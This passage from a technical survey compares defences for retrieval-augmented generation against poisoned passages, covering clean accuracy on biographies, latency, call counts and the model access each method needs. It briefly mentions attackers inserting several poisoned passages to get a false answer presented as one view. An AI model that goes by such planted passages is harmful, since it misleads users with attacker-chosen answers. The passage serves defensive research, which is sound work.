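*ReliabilityRAG* acknowledges that its method assumes a consistent majority, which an ambiguous question may not have. It suggests that a future version could look for several large, highly ranked sets of consistent passages, then present each view or ask the user what they meant. Asking "Which Michael Jordan?" would solve the problem at little risk. Presenting every well-supported view would be riskier, because an attacker with several poisoned passages could get Mount Fuji listed as one of the views.

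### Detail in long answers

A short answer needs one fact, while a biography may need dozens, many of which appear in only one source. For biographies, Xiang and colleagues set the keyword threshold to min(0.4n, 4), where n is the number of passages that produce an answer, so with ten answers a phrase must appear in at least four. A birthplace might pass, but the name of a doctoral supervisor probably wouldn't. The model then writes the biography from the surviving phrases and has to fill the gaps with what it learned in training.

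The table shows grades out of 100 from the tests in *ReliabilityRAG* for biographies written without an attack, averaged over Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o-mini. With 50 passages, *ReliabilityRAG* uses its sampling version.

| System | Ten passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| *ReliabilityRAG* | 75.5 | 74.7 |
| InstructRAG | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| AstuteRAG | 62.6 | 64.5 |
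| RobustRAG, keywords | 58.6 | 61.2 |

Keyword aggregation loses 17 points with ten passages, and *ReliabilityRAG* loses none. Adding more passages barely helps keyword aggregation, because a rare detail still falls below the threshold.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RobustRAG, because its decoding aggregation is designed for long text. In the RobustRAG paper's own tests, which used a different grader, the version of decoding aggregation tuned for clean performance lost only 1 point with Llama-2-7B and 7 with Mistral-7B. Keyword aggregation lost 10 to 17 points, with the largest loss on GPT-3.5.

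### Delay

RobustRAG calls the model once per passage, but using ten passages doesn't make it ten times slower. Xiang and colleagues measured the average time per question, in seconds, with Mistral-7B and ten passages on one A100 processor. Worked examples are sample questions and answers included in the prompt.

| Task | Ordinary RAG | Keywords | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, one worked example | 0.44 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
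| Short answers, four worked examples | 0.46 | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| Biographies, one worked example | 7.69 | 14.90 | 9.62 |

Across all reported tests, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. The slowdown is moderate because each call processes only one passage. With ten passages of P tokens each and E tokens in the rest of the prompt, ordinary RAG processes E + 10P tokens, while isolation processes 10(E + P). The extra 9E tokens come from repeating the instructions, the question and the worked examples.

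The timings fit this account. Going from one worked example to four added 0.02 seconds to ordinary RAG, 0.46 to keyword aggregation and 0.81 to decoding aggregation. Xiang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model so that it needs no examples, or using software that processes the shared text only once. Keyword aggregation also takes longer because the model must finish all the separate answers before starting the final one. This delay probably explains why keyword aggregation nearly doubles the time needed to write a biography.

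*RAGSentinel* found a much larger slowdown. On Natural Questions, RobustRAG took 3.15 seconds per question, 6.4 times as long as ordinary RAG, which took 0.49 seconds. These tests ran on L40S processors, but the hardware is unlikely to be the main reason, because ordinary RAG took about as long on the A100. The paper does not report whether RobustRAG's separate calls ran in parallel or which aggregation rule was timed. If RobustRAG used keyword aggregation and ran its 11 calls one after another, each would have taken about 0.29 seconds, which is plausible for a short prompt.

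In the same tests, AstuteRAG took 2.29 seconds and RAGSentinel took 0.99. RAGSentinel calls the answering model only once and runs its 11 other passes through a separate encoder.

*ReliabilityRAG* took 0.61 seconds with Mistral-7B and ten passages, compared with 0.17 for ordinary RAG. With 50 passages, its sampling version took 1.32 seconds, compared with 0.25. *ReliabilityRAG* attributes most of the delay to generating the separate answers and suggests using a smaller model for that stage. But with 50 passages, the timed stages add up to only about 0.66 seconds, half of the total, so a smaller model might save less time than expected. The reported times are medians, chosen to exclude occasional stalls that users would still experience.

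An extra half-second hardly matters to a user who already waits several seconds for an answer. The operator still pays for the extra computation, because running calls in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the number of tokens. MADAM-RAG is especially expensive because it can make up to 33 calls for ten passages over three rounds. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B on FaithEval, its summarising step added 19 points of accuracy and the repeated rounds only 5.3, so a single round may be enough for many uses.

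### Access to the model

Some defences work with any service that returns text, while others need access that only the model's operator has. The table shows what each method requires from the model that writes the answer, and how many calls it makes for ten passages.

| Method | Access required | Calls | Other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, vote | text output | 10 | – |
| RobustRAG, keywords | text output | 11 | keyword extractor |
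| RobustRAG, decoding | token probabilities | 10 for each token | – |
| *ReliabilityRAG* | text output | 11 | NLI model |
| MADAM-RAG | text output | up to 33 | – |
| *RAGSentinel* | text output | 1 | open encoder |
| PRA-RAG | vector input, or text with a second model | 1 | text encoder |
| Attention-Variance Filter | attention weights, which a substitute model can supply | up to 3 | – |
| CrAM | ability to change attention weights | 1 | credibility scores |
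| SDAG | control of the attention mask | 1 | – |

Decoding aggregation is a bigger problem on a commercial service than the number of calls suggests. An operator who runs the model can store its computation for earlier tokens and reuse it for the next one. Xiang and colleagues point out that with separate calls, the service would process the whole prompt again each time. A 20-token answer from ten passages would take 200 calls, one per token for each passage.

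The attention filter's scores depend on a response from the model, so the filter can need three model calls when one poisoned passage is suspected. The model answers once so that the system can sort the passages, and again so that the system can score them. If the system removes a passage, the model answers a third time.

Customers of closed services can use the filter with attention weights from a substitute model, but this may reduce clean accuracy further. With GPT-4o and attention weights from Mistral-7B, counting all tokens, Choudhary and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 69.8% to 63.0% on RealtimeQA and from 61.2% to 55.8% on Natural Questions. The four models that supplied their own weights lost an average of about 4 and 3 points, respectively. Keyword aggregation, which needs only text, did better than the filter with GPT-4o, at 64.2% and 60.4%.
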